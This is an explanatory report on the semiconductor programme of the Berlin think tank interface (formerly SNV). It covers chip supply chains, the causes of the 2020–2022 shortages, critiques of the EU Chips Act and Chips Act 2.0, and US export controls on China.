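# The semiconductor programme of the think tank interface: chip supply chains, European chip policy and AI compute

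## The programme and its account of how chips are made

Interface is a technology-policy think tank in Berlin, called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) until 2024. Since 2020 it has run a research programme on semiconductors (the memory chips, processors and sensors inside computers, cars, power grids and hospital equipment). Jan-Peter Kleinhans built the programme. He joined SNV in 2014 to work on the security of internet-connected consumer devices, and in 2018 turned to mobile networks and the question of how far a country could trust the makers of its 5G equipment. Interface's staff profile *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* traces his interest in chips to that work. Julia Christina Hess now leads the programme. Her profile, interface's *Julia Christina Hess*, says she arrived in 2019 and first studied AI and foreign policy. She probably took over in 2024. Kleinhans published a paper with the programme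 that July, and a copy of the programme page from that October, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Global Chip Dynamics*, lists only Hess.

The programme began under the name "Technology and Geopolitics". According to its current page, interface's *Global Chip Dynamics*, it examines how Europe can secure its chip supply while shocks and geopolitics keep unsettling the industry, and how Europe can become more competitive amid US-China tension, China's push for self-reliance and Europe's own sustainability goals. The Dutch economics ministry, the Finnish and Swedish foreign ministries, the German Federal Foreign Office and Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency funded the early work. The early papers carry a note that their views are not necessarily those of the ministries. By 2023 Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, was supporting the programme.

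### From design to packaged chip

In October 2020 the programme published the primer on which its later papers build, Kleinhans and Baisakova's *The global semiconductor value chain*. The semiconductor value chain is the steps and suppliers, across many countries, that turn a chip design into a finished chip. In the three main steps, engineers design the chip, a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) manufactures it, and another plant cuts, tests and packages the result. Intel does most of this in-house. AMD sells processors that compete directly with Intel's but owns no fab. TSMC in Taiwan makes AMD's processors, and another company, SPIL, packages them. The industry calls a company like AMD "fabless" and a contract manufacturer like TSMC a "foundry".

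Chip design requires engineers' time, specialised software and licensed circuit blocks, and produces a complete plan for a chip. The cost alone keeps many companies out. A design for the 10-nanometre process node cost around $170 million in 2016, and one for 5 nanometres cost more than $540 million in 2020. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means smaller transistors and a denser chip.) US companies such as Qualcomm and Nvidia led the market for fabless companies, which design chips but do not manufacture them, by a wide margin, with Taiwan second. Chinese companies held 15 percent of this market in 2019, well ahead of Europe. Europe has not caught up since. Fabless companies now earn roughly half of the world's chip revenue, and the EU's share of fabless revenue is below 1 percent.

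Chip designers use electronic design automation software to place billions of transistors, which they could not do by hand. In 2020 this software came from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor. The German group Siemens had bought Mentor in 2017, but Mentor stayed in the United States. These vendors spent more than 35 percent of revenue on research, the highest rate Kleinhans and Baisakova found anywhere in the chain. They also helped fabs develop new process nodes, so a newcomer would need the fabs' cooperation as well as good software. The vendors strengthened their position further by buying smaller rivals; Synopsys had acquired more than 46 companies or technologies since 2010. The market looks much the same today. The research firm IDC put Synopsys's share at 32 percent in 2024, Cadence's at 30 percent and the Siemens business's at 15 percent, compared with 1 percent for the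 Chinese vendor Empyrean.

Engineers can license blocks of a chip's design, from a USB interface to a processor core, instead of designing everything from scratch. The main obstacle for a competitor is existing software, which runs only on the processor architecture it was written for. Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2016, licenses the architecture behind both Android phones and iPhones. Only Intel, AMD and Taiwan's VIA hold the patents needed for x86, the architecture of most personal computers.

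A fab uses the finished design, blank wafers, chemicals and gases to make wafers that each carry many copies of the circuit. A modern fab cost more than $15 billion in 2020, and TSMC expected to spend about $19.5 billion on its next one. Production is also difficult. It takes hundreds of steps on dozens of types of machine, and even experienced manufacturers regularly struggle when they introduce a new node. TSMC held more than half of the foundry market in 2019. TSMC and Samsung were the only foundries offering 7 nanometres or below, while SMIC, China's largest foundry, had just reached 14 nanometres, more than four years after TSMC.

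Kleinhans and Baisakova thought it highly unlikely that this picture would change much within five to ten years. So far their forecast has held for the companies and slightly less well for the locations. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, and a Japanese newcomer, Rapidus, has produced 2-nanometre prototypes and plans mass production in 2027. Taiwan and South Korea still have most of the leading-edge capacity. Europe has 8.1 percent of world capacity across all nodes, according to ZVEI (2025), the German electrical industry's association. ZVEI, which represents companies that would receive any further investment, expects Europe's share to fall to 5.9 percent by 2045 without it.

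Fabs buy their machines from a small group of specialists. Deposition machines add material to the wafer, lithography machines mark out the pattern, and etching machines remove the unwanted material. The largest vendors in 2019 were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML had a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which Kleinhans and Baisakova describe as essential below 7 nanometres. A competitor would have to replicate ASML's network of 5,000 suppliers, some of which are the only source in the world for their part. ASML also depends on very few buyers, with South Korea and Taiwan accounting for almost 64 percent of its sales in 2019.

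Impurities in the chemicals must not exceed one part per billion, and a fab tunes its process to the exact product it buys. Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and Sumitomo dominated a market of about $40 billion, with BASF, Linde and Merck as the main European suppliers. More recent figures show that the leading suppliers vary by chemical. Japanese suppliers have around 90 percent of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive film that receives the circuit pattern. Merck and France's Air Liquide together have more than half of the market for advanced precursors, the compounds from which fabs grow layers a few atoms thick. The primer's map leaves out mining and refining, which is a real gap because China produces 94 percent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in radio and power chips.

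Wafers are flat discs of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. Their supply is similarly concentrated, though the sums involved are smaller. More than 20 companies supplied them in the 1990s; by 2020 five controlled 90 percent of the market, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan. Since wafers made up only 5 to 10 percent of a fab's operating costs, Kleinhans and Baisakova saw little reason for the supplier market to change.

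Assembly, the last step, turns the processed wafer into tested chips in protective packages. The industry calls this step the back-end and the work in the fab the front-end. Assembly needs more labour and less capital than the front-end, and a new line cost $100 million to $200 million in 2018. Taiwanese companies had 53 percent of the contract market in 2019, the American company Amkor 13 percent, and Chinese companies more than 19 percent after a decade of rapid gains. Kleinhans and Baisakova counted this among the less concentrated markets in the chain, but some of what the packaging companies buy comes from fewer suppliers. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, now supplies 95 percent of the insulating film in the substrates that connect processors to circuit boards.

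Trade statistics offer an outside check on the primer. In *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a study at the ifo Institute in Munich partly funded by the chipmaker Infineon, Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025) used customs data to track 72 chip-related products. They found $1.2 trillion of trade in 2022 and only nine countries that regularly rank among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment, which fits the primer's account of a few countries that depend on one another. Another result seems to conflict with the primer. China, Taiwan and South Korea account for about half of all exports of finished chips, whereas Kleinhans and Baisakova gave China "a relatively small presence". Most of their market shares are based on the home country of the company that sells the chip, while customs data record the country that ships it. TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron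 all run plants in China, so the country can be an important location for the industry even while its own companies lag.

### Four features and the shortages of 2020 to 2022

A year after the primer, a sudden chip shortage stopped car factories around the world. In *Understanding the global chip shortages*, Kleinhans and Hess (2021) explained the shortage by how the industry normally works. They list six characteristics of the industry, including its need for deep expertise and its spread across borders. The programme's later arguments rely mostly on the other four.

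Thousands of specialised companies contribute to a modern chip. Specialisation makes each of them very good at one thing but leaves its customers with few alternative suppliers. Tokyo Electron, for instance, had 90 percent of the world market for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern.

By 2021 a leading-edge fab cost $20 billion. A large one needed around 20 of ASML's most advanced machines at $175 million each, or about $3.5 billion for one type of tool. Owners recover this money only if they run the fab around the clock with at least 80 percent of its capacity in use, so they keep little spare capacity and wait for firm demand before they build.

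Chip production is slow and hard to speed up. A chip may need 1,500 manufacturing steps. The front-end stage, wafer fabrication, takes 12 weeks on average and sometimes 20. With the back-end stage of assembly, testing and packaging, an order can take more than six months.

Chip customers are locked in to their suppliers because engineers design each chip for one fab's process. Moving a chip from Samsung's 7-nanometre node to TSMC's requires an almost complete redesign, which takes years for an advanced chip. Fabs are also locked in to their own suppliers, since a machine may run best with the chemicals of the company that helped develop it.

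Then demand jumped. People working from home bought laptops and game consoles, and data centres bought servers. Some Chinese companies began hoarding chips after US export bans hit the telecoms company Huawei. Global chip sales in the third quarter of 2021 were 28 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because prices had risen. Fabs were already running at 95 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2020. Companies outside the industry could not switch to making chips the way distilleries had switched to making hand sanitiser within weeks of the pandemic's start.

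Carmakers had made things worse for themselves by cancelling chip orders in the first half of 2020, when they expected a slump. Consumer-electronics companies took the free capacity, and car sales then recovered sooner than expected. The carmakers held almost no stock and were minor customers, as automotive chips make up less than 12 percent of the market. They also could not turn to any fab with a free slot, because safety rules require certification of the production process itself. Even a fab with room would have needed four to six months.

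Other shortages had different causes. Unimicron, a Taiwanese maker of chip substrates, had two fires in four months. Its customers turned to Nan Ya, which had 6 percent of the market and could not make up the loss. Packaging companies that wanted more wire-bonding machines for older types of chip had to wait 40 to 50 weeks for delivery. In February 2021 a snowstorm cut the power in Austin, Texas, and Samsung, NXP and Infineon halted their plants for weeks. Samsung's customers could not take their designs elsewhere. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so a short outage can destroy up to twelve weeks of work.

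Estimates of the damage vary widely. Forecasts made in 2021 put carmakers' losses that year at between 6.3 and 7.1 million vehicles. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, later put the figure at nearly eight million and gave an estimated cost to the US economy of $240 billion. The UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, put the loss at 11.3 million cars in 2021 and a further 7 million in 2022.

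Kleinhans and Hess think governments could do less than they hoped. A new fab needs high utilisation as much as an old one does, so subsidies add capacity without adding slack. Slack costs money, and they ask, "Who pays for that if not their customers?" They point to customers who prepay for guaranteed capacity or place orders they cannot cancel, and to Toyota, whose stock of critical chips seems to have kept its production lines running longer than most. Governments could still encourage a wider geographic spread and better information about supply.

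Kleinhans and Hess's reasoning about incentives is persuasive, and the market's downturn in 2022 fits the cycle of boom and bust they describe. Their evidence for the individual causes is thinner. They chose four cases to illustrate the mechanisms, and these cannot be used to estimate how much of the lost car production was due to hoarding, fires or the carmakers' own cancellations.

### Access, leverage and resilience

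The primer had closed with three policy questions, which Kleinhans and Baisakova left for later papers to answer. The first was how a country can keep its access to foreign suppliers, a matter for trade and foreign policy because any of the main chip-making countries can cut the others off. Japan had done something close to this in July 2019, when it restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean fabs relied on. The second was how a country can build leverage. Since no government can have the whole chain at home, they advise each to strengthen the companies that already hold key positions. The third was how the chain can become more resilient. They recommend diversifying production where it is concentrated, above all in contract manufacturing, and call TSMC potentially the most critical single point of failure in the industry.

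Kleinhans and Baisakova describe the three as different but related, though the three conflict in places. Leverage comes from chokepoints, which are steps so concentrated in a few companies or countries that they can block everyone else. Resilience means having fewer chokepoints. ASML's monopoly protects Europe because every fab outside Europe depends on it, and that dependence leaves those fabs exposed. A government that wants both leverage and resilience has to decide which chokepoints it wants removed, and it will tend to choose those held by others.

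### Counting papers and funding rounds

Market shares reflect past investment in an industry. In 2023 the programme published two data studies that looked to research and start-ups for earlier signs of strength.

interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), with "RELOADED" added to its title, counts 17,518 papers at three leading chip conferences between 1995 and 2022. The United States, Japan and the EU contributed the most over the whole period, but Japan's total comes largely from the earlier years. The first edition (2021) put Japan's share at almost 40 percent in 1995 and below 10 percent in 2020. Chinese universities and institutes had practically no presence in 1995, but in 2022 China contributed 86 papers and the EU 90.

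Worldwide, universities and research institutes have written more of these papers than companies since about 2010. The shift is starker in Europe, where public research organisations accounted for 36 percent of the EU's papers in 2022, twice the share of EU companies. Most of that 36 percent came from two organisations, imec in Belgium and CEA-Leti in France. In 2019, imec alone contributed to 48 papers, while the entire EU chip industry contributed to 26. Since 2011, Europe's universities and institutes have also written more papers with companies headquartered outside the EU than with companies inside it. Interface sees this as both a benefit and a risk, because foreign partners bring investment but may take the resulting intellectual property home. It urged those implementing the EU Chips Act, which supports chip research and fabs, to pay attention to the decline in industrial research.

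A paper count is only rough evidence for that conclusion. Companies may be doing less research, or they may be doing as much and publishing less of it, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The study leaves out patents and research spending. A company's nationality is also hard to assign. STMicroelectronics does most of its research in France and Italy but has its legal seat in Switzerland. French industry wrote 190 papers with European research organisations if papers are counted by the address they list, but only 51 if they are counted by company headquarters.

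The second study, *Who is funding the chips of the future?* (Hess, Denkena and colleagues, 2023), draws on 1,418 funding rounds from 2020 to 2022, covering 1,144 start-ups and 2,741 investors. Its unit is the transaction, meaning one investor's part in one round, so a round with five investors counts five times whatever its size. The study uses this unit because companies disclosed the amounts only in part or not at all for more than a third of the rounds. China had 688 of the start-ups, the United States 204 and the EU 99. Chinese investors made 95 percent of their investments at home, American investors 67 percent and Taiwanese investors 6 percent. More than half of the start-ups worked on chip design, which needs no cleanroom and far less money up front than a fab, though it can still mean years without revenue. Of the 25 start-ups with the most funding in the sample, 20 were Chinese and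 none came from the EU.

The sample comes from the monthly blog posts of one journalist, Jesse Allen of the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, with gaps filled from the business database Crunchbase. Rounds in the data rise from 136 in 2020 to 951 in 2022, and Hess and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase may reflect more thorough blogging. Their own comparison with EqualOcean, a Chinese market analyst, suggests the same. EqualOcean counted 171 rounds for Chinese chip start-ups in 2020 and 287 in 2021, while Hess and colleagues have 18 and 132, so their growth figures are close to useless. China's lead looks solid, since the data firm PitchBook also found it in 2022, though with a 56 percent share rather than 70. Europe is harder to judge, because the 504 chip start-ups that Bailey (2023) counted for the news site Sifted in *Europe's semiconductor startups, in data*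 cover Europe as a whole and apparently did not need a recent funding round to be included.

Neither study measures dependence, the subject of the primer. A hundred start-ups designing similar AI chips add a hundred to a country's total but may not change its position in the supply chain, while a company that makes a machine nobody else can make barely changes the total.

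## What the programme says about the EU Chips Act

The EU aims for at least 20 percent of the world's chip production, by value, to take place in Europe by 2030. The main law behind this goal is the EU Chips Act, which the European Commission proposed in February 2022 and which came into force in September 2023. The Act has three parts. The first, the Chips for Europe Initiative, pays for shared research facilities, including pilot lines (small production lines where companies try out new processes), an online platform for chip designers and competence centres in the member states. The second, on security of supply, gives governments a way to subsidise fabs of a kind that Europe does not yet have. The third, on monitoring and crisis response, created a European Semiconductor Board, on which the member states sit, and gives the Commission emergency powers during a shortage.

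The programme has criticised the Act since it was a draft. It published three papers on monitoring and crisis response in 2022 and one on the 20 percent target in 2024.

### Where the 20 percent came from

Kleinhans (2024), in *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, traces the EU's 20 percent target to a speech. The Commission's industrial strategy of March 2020 did not mention chips and referred to microelectronics only in passing. Four months later Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said at the Hannover Messe trade fair that Europe should make processors at 2 to 3 nanometres and reach 20 percent of world capacity in value. There was no sign yet of a chip shortage, but a bill to subsidise American fabs had reached the US Congress a month earlier. Most member states signed a declaration on chips that December, but it did not include the 20 percent target.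 The Commission revived the target in March 2021 in its Digital Compass, a list of digital targets for the decade. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* dates the goal from the Digital Compass, but Breton had announced it eight months earlier.

The target also drew support from a September 2020 report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, in which Europe's share of world capacity fell from 44 percent in the 1990s to about 8 percent in 2020. Chief executives who wanted subsidies for European fabs soon quoted the decline. Kleinhans replies that Europe's share never exceeded 15 percent in the past 40 years. The American chart covers only fabs that use 8-inch or 12-inch wafers and start more than 5,000 of them a month. Many fabs of the early 1990s used smaller wafers, so the chart omits much of what the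 world then produced. Kleinhans has the stronger case, especially as his figure comes from the European chip industry's own association, whose members stood to gain from a story of decline. On his figure, meeting the target would take Europe's share above anything it had in four decades, rather than restore part of a lost share.

Breton's department drafted most of the Act in a hurry, with unusually little input from the rest of the Commission. In November 2021 Breton told Intel's chief executive that the EU wanted to be "pretty comparable" to the United States in speed and subsidies.

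### What a share of production would buy

Kleinhans does not oppose subsidies for fabs. He thinks a production share can be a sensible goal for steel, energy or vaccines, but a poor one for chips.

One reason is that fabs are specialised. A fab for leading-edge memory cannot make power chips for charging cars or image sensors for phones. Even if Europe reached 20 percent, it would still depend on foreign fabs for most types of chip.

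Finished products also need many types of chip. A phone, a car or a cash machine contains memory, microcontrollers (small chips that control a device), voltage regulators and processors from all over the world. The manufacturer cannot ship the product if even a few are missing.

Fabs in Europe, such as those in Dresden and in Crolles, near Grenoble, also depend on other countries. They buy wafers, chemicals and machines from Japan and the United States, and typically send their finished wafers to Taiwan, China or Malaysia for packaging because Europe has very little capacity for that step.

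An AI data centre needs AI accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models), memory and power chips, among many others. TSMC makes essentially all leading accelerators in Taiwan, but Kleinhans points out that Taiwan has minuscule capacity for leading-edge memory and modern power chips, so even Taiwan could not equip a data centre by itself. If Europe reached 20 percent by building more power-chip fabs, where it is already strong, it would still import the accelerators and memory. If it built a leading-edge fab for accelerators instead, it would still import the memory, and the new fab would need Japanese wafers, American machines and probably Asian packaging.

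This is a convincing case that 20 percent would not make Europe self-sufficient. Kleinhans also says that more domestic manufacturing would not make Europe more resilient at all, which is too strong. Extra capacity helps when the missing chip is one that a European fab can make. In 2020 Kleinhans and Baisakova recommended spreading contract manufacturing across more countries, and a new foundry in Europe does that. A percentage is a poor target because a plant that relieves a chokepoint counts no more towards it than one that adds to a glut.

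The Commission responds that dependence on a few foreign suppliers exposes European carmakers, energy companies and defence firms to disruption and blackmail, so Europe needs more capacity of its own. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* is closer to Kleinhans on what Europe should do now, but considers the 20 percent goal a reasonable response at the time.

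### Strategic indispensability

Kleinhans would rather the EU learned from Japan. Japan's economic-security policy aims at strategic indispensability, which means keeping other countries dependent on Japanese suppliers as protection against coercion. A government with this aim looks for foreign dependence on its companies as well as for their own dependence on other countries. For example, a state-backed Japanese fund bought JSR, a leading maker of photoresist, and took it off the stock market to strengthen the country's chip-materials industry. Japan can judge its success by how many of its suppliers the world's chipmakers cannot do without. Kleinhans argues that the United States can judge its own by whether its technological lead over China grows or at least holds. The EU's only measure is whether it has more fabs, start-ups and researchers.

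The approach suits Europe, which has ASML and several strong suppliers of chemicals and power chips, but it has limits that Kleinhans does not discuss. Being indispensable can deter a government from cutting Europe off, but it does not protect against earthquakes or fires, and much of the trouble in 2021 came from accidents and bad planning. A threat to withhold machines or chemicals also has to be believable. Kleinhans and Hess warned in 2022 that European export restrictions would bring retaliation and make European suppliers look unreliable. Foreign governments that know this may doubt that Europe would ever use its leverage.

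### Why governments would not see a shortage coming

In its 2022 draft of the Act, the Commission wanted national authorities to watch "early warning indicators" and collect companies' expected demand for each family of chips. It argued that industry's own monitoring schemes each cover individual supply chains and miss some industries that use chips. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (2022), the programme agrees that the industry is opaque but doubts that officials could predict shortages.

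Officials would first have to get the data. Chip companies had little to gain from sharing it, and the draft did not explain how governments would earn their trust. When the US Commerce Department asked for information about the shortages in September 2021, only 44 of the 164 replies came from chip companies. Officials would then have to outdo professional forecasters. Between 2014 and 2021, analysts' one-year forecasts of the chip market were off by about 6 percent on average, and errors above 10 percent were quite normal. Around the turn of 2015, every analyst firm in the sample predicted growth, but the market shrank. The Commission planned nine additional full-time posts for this work and everything else in the Act.

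The programme wanted governments to set transparency standards and leave the monitoring to chip companies and their customers, because even a correct warning might be of little use to a government. If an earthquake stops production of a microcontroller, whether a washing-machine factory has to close depends on its stock, its distributors' stock, and whether another company's chip would fit or another foundry could take over. The factory's owner can find these things out and act on them, but a ministry cannot shift production or search for substitutes.

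The forecasting evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns total sales. A sudden rise in delivery times for one type of chip could be a useful warning even in a year when everyone misjudges the whole market. The objection about data has held up better. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the plan for a second Chips Act, reports that data collection under the first one "remains fragmented and sensitive" and limits the Commission's ability to anticipate disruptions.

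### Mapping as the government's job

Governments need to understand the chip industry, if only because they now restrict its exports and screen foreign investments in it. In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, Kleinhans (2022) proposes a slower kind of study, which he calls mapping. A permanent unit would examine inputs such as chemicals, production steps such as 28-nanometre manufacturing, and products such as memory chips. For each, it would ask who controls the market, what keeps newcomers out and what the technology is used for. The unit could start with one narrow market, such as photoresist for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and update its findings every six months, since chokepoints rarely change faster than that.

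The US restrictions on Huawei show why officials might want such a unit. Huawei's share of the smartphone processor market fell from 7 percent at the end of 2020 to 1 percent in early 2022. Over the same period, the share of another Chinese designer, UNISOC, rose from 4 to 11 percent, and the company hired many of Huawei's engineers. A government that had studied the market beforehand would have been more likely to foresee this.

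The Commission could reply that it was already doing such work. It had published a review of Europe's dependencies in 2021, and the Act as adopted provides for a strategic mapping of the sector. Kleinhans complained in 2024 that the results lacked the detail to guide decisions, partly because many member states had responded only half-heartedly to the Commission's requests. He blamed a shortage of staff. The US Commerce Department's chips office had more than 140 people by August 2023, while the Commission had "two handfuls" working on chips full time. Germany was likely to give a few fab projects more than €20 billion without having written any chip strategy. He recommends that each government study its own chip industry, decide what it wants from that industry, and employ a few officials who work on nothing else.

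### Crisis tools made for vaccines

The draft Act and its accompanying recommendation contained three emergency tools familiar from the pandemic. Under common purchasing, the Commission buys on behalf of several member states. Priority-rated orders let it require a subsidised fab to serve a critical sector first. Export authorisation lets governments hold back goods that Europe needs. In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, Kleinhans and Hess (2022) assess these tools and national stockpiles at each level of the value chain and find no case where any of them is reliably effective.

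Common purchasing works for a vaccine because everyone needs the same product. A modern car contains about a thousand chips, which differ between manufacturers and even between models. The companies in a critical sector would first have to agree on a set of chips that they all use.

Priority orders cannot shorten production, which takes about five months. In a fab at full capacity, they only delay another customer's chips, and they do nothing if the bottleneck is a missing chemical or a packaging plant in Asia.

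Export limits could backfire. A fab uses more than 50 types of machine from Europe, the United States and Japan, so reserving European machines for a European fab would not be enough to equip it, and the United States and Japan would surely retaliate. Kleinhans and Hess see some promise only in joint purchases or reserves of gases and chemicals that many fabs use, but they worry that companies would keep smaller stocks of their own if they expected a government to rescue them.

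The Commission defends priority orders as a last resort for hospitals, defence and other critical users, and maintains that "no other measure is as effective" to keep them supplied. Its 2026 text would exempt any fab that lacks the capacity or technical means to fill the order, and would protect fabs that accept one from claims by customers whose orders they fail to meet as a result. With these provisions, the Commission concedes much of what Kleinhans and Hess say. In their argument about production time, however, they overlook the wait before production starts. Five months is slow, but when a fab's order book is full, a hospital supplier without priority would also have to wait for the orders ahead of it. If a European fab already makes the chip, a priority order could save that extra wait. Such cases may be rare, and neither side gives an estimate.

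### Results so far

Progress towards the 20 percent target depends on what is counted. The target is for production by value, but Kleinhans notes that the Commission used revenue in Europe across the whole value chain, including chemicals and equipment, for its 2024 progress report. The Commission's latest figure, "less than 10%", covers only companies with headquarters in the EU. By that method, ASML's sales count even though it makes no chips, while a fab in Germany owned by TSMC or Intel would add nothing.

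The EU will almost certainly miss the target on any of these measures. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent for 2030. The boom in AI hardware makes the target even harder to reach, because it is a share of a fast-growing market. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), world chip revenue was $796 billion in 2025 and may reach $1.51 trillion in 2026. At that rate, doubling their sales in a year would raise European companies' share only from 10 to about 10.5 percent.

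Companies and governments have committed more than €52 billion to production facilities under the Act, and five pilot lines exist. In July 2025, Intel cancelled the largest project, two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg for which Germany had promised it about €10 billion. Kleinhans had argued in April 2021 that there was little business case for a 2-nanometre fab in Europe. The cancellation fits that view, although Intel was also short of money. The European Commission concludes from lost and delayed projects that Europe's sovereignty "has not yet materially improved".

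The defence of the Act is that fabs take years to build and that its evaluation covered only the period up to November 2025. In Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes, what about budget*, Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official responsible for chips, credits the Act with reversing two decades of decline. Industry groups praise the Act's intention more than its design. SEMI (2025), the association of chip-equipment and materials makers, called it "bold and timely". *From Crisis to Strategic Vision* (2025), from the technology manufacturers' association Orgalim, lists "overambitious targets" and too little industry involvement among its faults.

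### Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Act with Chips Act 2.0, which would keep the three parts but change much of their content. Several of the changes are similar to ones the programme had suggested.

The proposal sets no new production target, but the old one remains in the EU's separate programme of digital goals. The Commission still intends to use Europe's share of world production and changes in market concentration as signs of success. Indispensability is now among the official aims. To qualify as a "strategic project", which would bring faster permits and possible EU money, an investment would have to improve the "indispensability, resilience and prosperity" of Europe's chip industry. The top priority, however, is a leading-edge foundry with advanced packaging, which might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. This is close to what Breton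 originally wanted, though having packaging on site would avoid one of the dependencies Kleinhans describes.

The Commission has moved much closer to the programme's position on monitoring. It would still watch early warning indicators, but would also provide about €70 million for an industry-run platform where companies pool data about their supply chains. In return, members would get warnings and anonymised analysis, and would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests for information before a crisis. These benefits would give chip companies the incentive to share data that was missing in 2022. Subsidised fabs might have to join regardless, because membership is a condition of the special status many of them would seek. The strategic mapping would continue, mainly with public and commercial data, and would also cover the likely effects of the crisis tools.

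The new proposal keeps priority orders and common purchasing as emergency measures. It does not include export authorisation among them, though the European Semiconductor Board could advise on protective measures under the EU's general export rules. A company could benefit from a priority order only if it had taken sensible precautions and still ran short, a condition Kleinhans and Hess had asked for in 2022. They had also complained that the first draft placed no requirements on the industries that buy chips. Under the new proposal, the Commission could classify a sector such as carmaking as "risk-prone" and, if advice failed, order its companies to hold stocks or find a second supplier.

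These similarities do not show that the programme influenced the Commission, since others wanted many of the same things. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby, called for "realistic, market-driven objectives" and for Europe to become indispensable in *Chips Act 2.0* (2025). Interface does not seem to have published a detailed response to the Commission's proposal.

Kleinhans's basic question, what the support is meant to achieve, also came up inside the Commission. In January 2026 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind draft laws, rejected the first impact assessment and asked how much sovereignty the Commission wanted for which types of chip. The board accepted a revised version in March but still found the risk of wasted money poorly analysed.

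Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law. Parliament has referred it to its industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), last updated on 20 November. Funding for the strategic projects is also uncertain because it depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which is still under negotiation. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the proposal in *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) but warns that it will succeed only with substantial and predictable funding.

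## Export controls, China and dependence between states

A supplier that nobody can replace gives its government leverage only if that government can stop it from selling. Governments usually do this with export controls, which forbid companies to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. The United States has tightened its controls on Chinese chip and telecoms companies since 2019, and the programme wrote most about these controls between 2022 and 2024. Kleinhans did much of that work with John Lee, director of the research firm East West Futures, and with Rhodium Group, an American firm that analyses China's economy.

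### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Shanghai start-up Biren designed an AI accelerator, the BR100, for TSMC to manufacture in Taiwan and for sale to Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department can block the sale under the foreign direct product rule, even though the designer, manufacturer and customers are all outside the United States.

The department starts from a list of American software and technology, including chip design software and the know-how behind many production machines. It then treats a foreign chip as a "direct product" of the listed items if engineers designed it with the software, or if the fab uses major machines built with the technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test, because almost every advanced fab has machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The last condition varies by rule. The rule written for Huawei depends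 on the customer, while the rules of 7 October 2022 cover any chip bound for China that exceeds certain performance thresholds. If a chip meets all the conditions, TSMC needs an American licence. It complies because it could otherwise lose access to American machines, spare parts and software.

US law also covers some foreign goods that contain American parts. A Dutch or Japanese machine is covered if controlled American components exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for sales to China. Machines below that threshold may fall outside this rule, so the United States also needed its allies to act. By early 2023 it had reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on machines for making processors at 14 nanometres and below.

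The 2022 performance thresholds allowed many Chinese chip designs. One threshold is a limit of 4,800 on a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI accelerator, scores 4,992, while a phone chip from UNISOC scores 64 and a self-driving chip from Horizon Robotics 1,024. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, a March 2023 note written with Kleinhans and Hess, concluded that such companies could keep competing abroad for years, though Washington might lower the limit at any time. Washington tightened the rules that October. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the new package as an attempt to deter leading chip companies from developing high-performance chips for the Chinese market, and to stop buyers from evading the rules through other countries.

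### The testimony of June 2022

Four months before the October controls, Kleinhans appeared before a commission that advises the US Congress on China. His *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022) identified chip design, which adds about half of a chip's value, as America's greatest strength. American fabless companies earned more than seven times as much as Chinese ones. The United States also led in design software and several types of production machine.

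China was strong in packaging, in mature-node chips (made with older processes and common in cars and machines) and increasingly in designing chips for phones and cloud computing. It was weak in the software, licensed circuit blocks, machines, chemicals and wafers that all of these need. The chokepoints in chipmaking therefore mostly favoured the United States and its allies. But Kleinhans warned against looking at chips alone, because China dominated neighbouring stages such as rare earth metals, circuit boards and the final assembly of electronics.

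He objected only to broad export controls. Governments buy only about 1 percent of the world's chips, so they have little influence as customers, and controls are one of the few tools that clearly hurt a targeted company. But American machine makers earned more than 30 percent of their sales in China and spent 10 to 15 percent of revenue on research, so sales lost to broad controls would mean less research. Chinese customers would also start to treat American suppliers as a risk and look for local ones. He asked Congress whether it would prefer a Chinese industry that is mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that competes in some markets and still depends on Western technology. He leaned towards the second and called for "minimal viable cooperation", since a government can only threaten to withhold something that the other side still buys.

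He also recommended a permanent government unit to map the industry, closer cooperation with allies, and pressure on chipmakers from the companies that buy chips. Chipmakers would move production to allied countries only if carmakers and electronics firms asked for it and paid more.

Several of these judgements have held up. The warning about neighbouring stages proved right in 2025, when the United States banned sales of chip design software to China in May, then lifted the ban in July as part of a deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare earth exports. The feared loss of sales has been slower to come. ASML's machine sales to China rose from €1.54 billion in 2018 to €6.36 billion in 2023, as Chinese fabs bought the machines they could still get.

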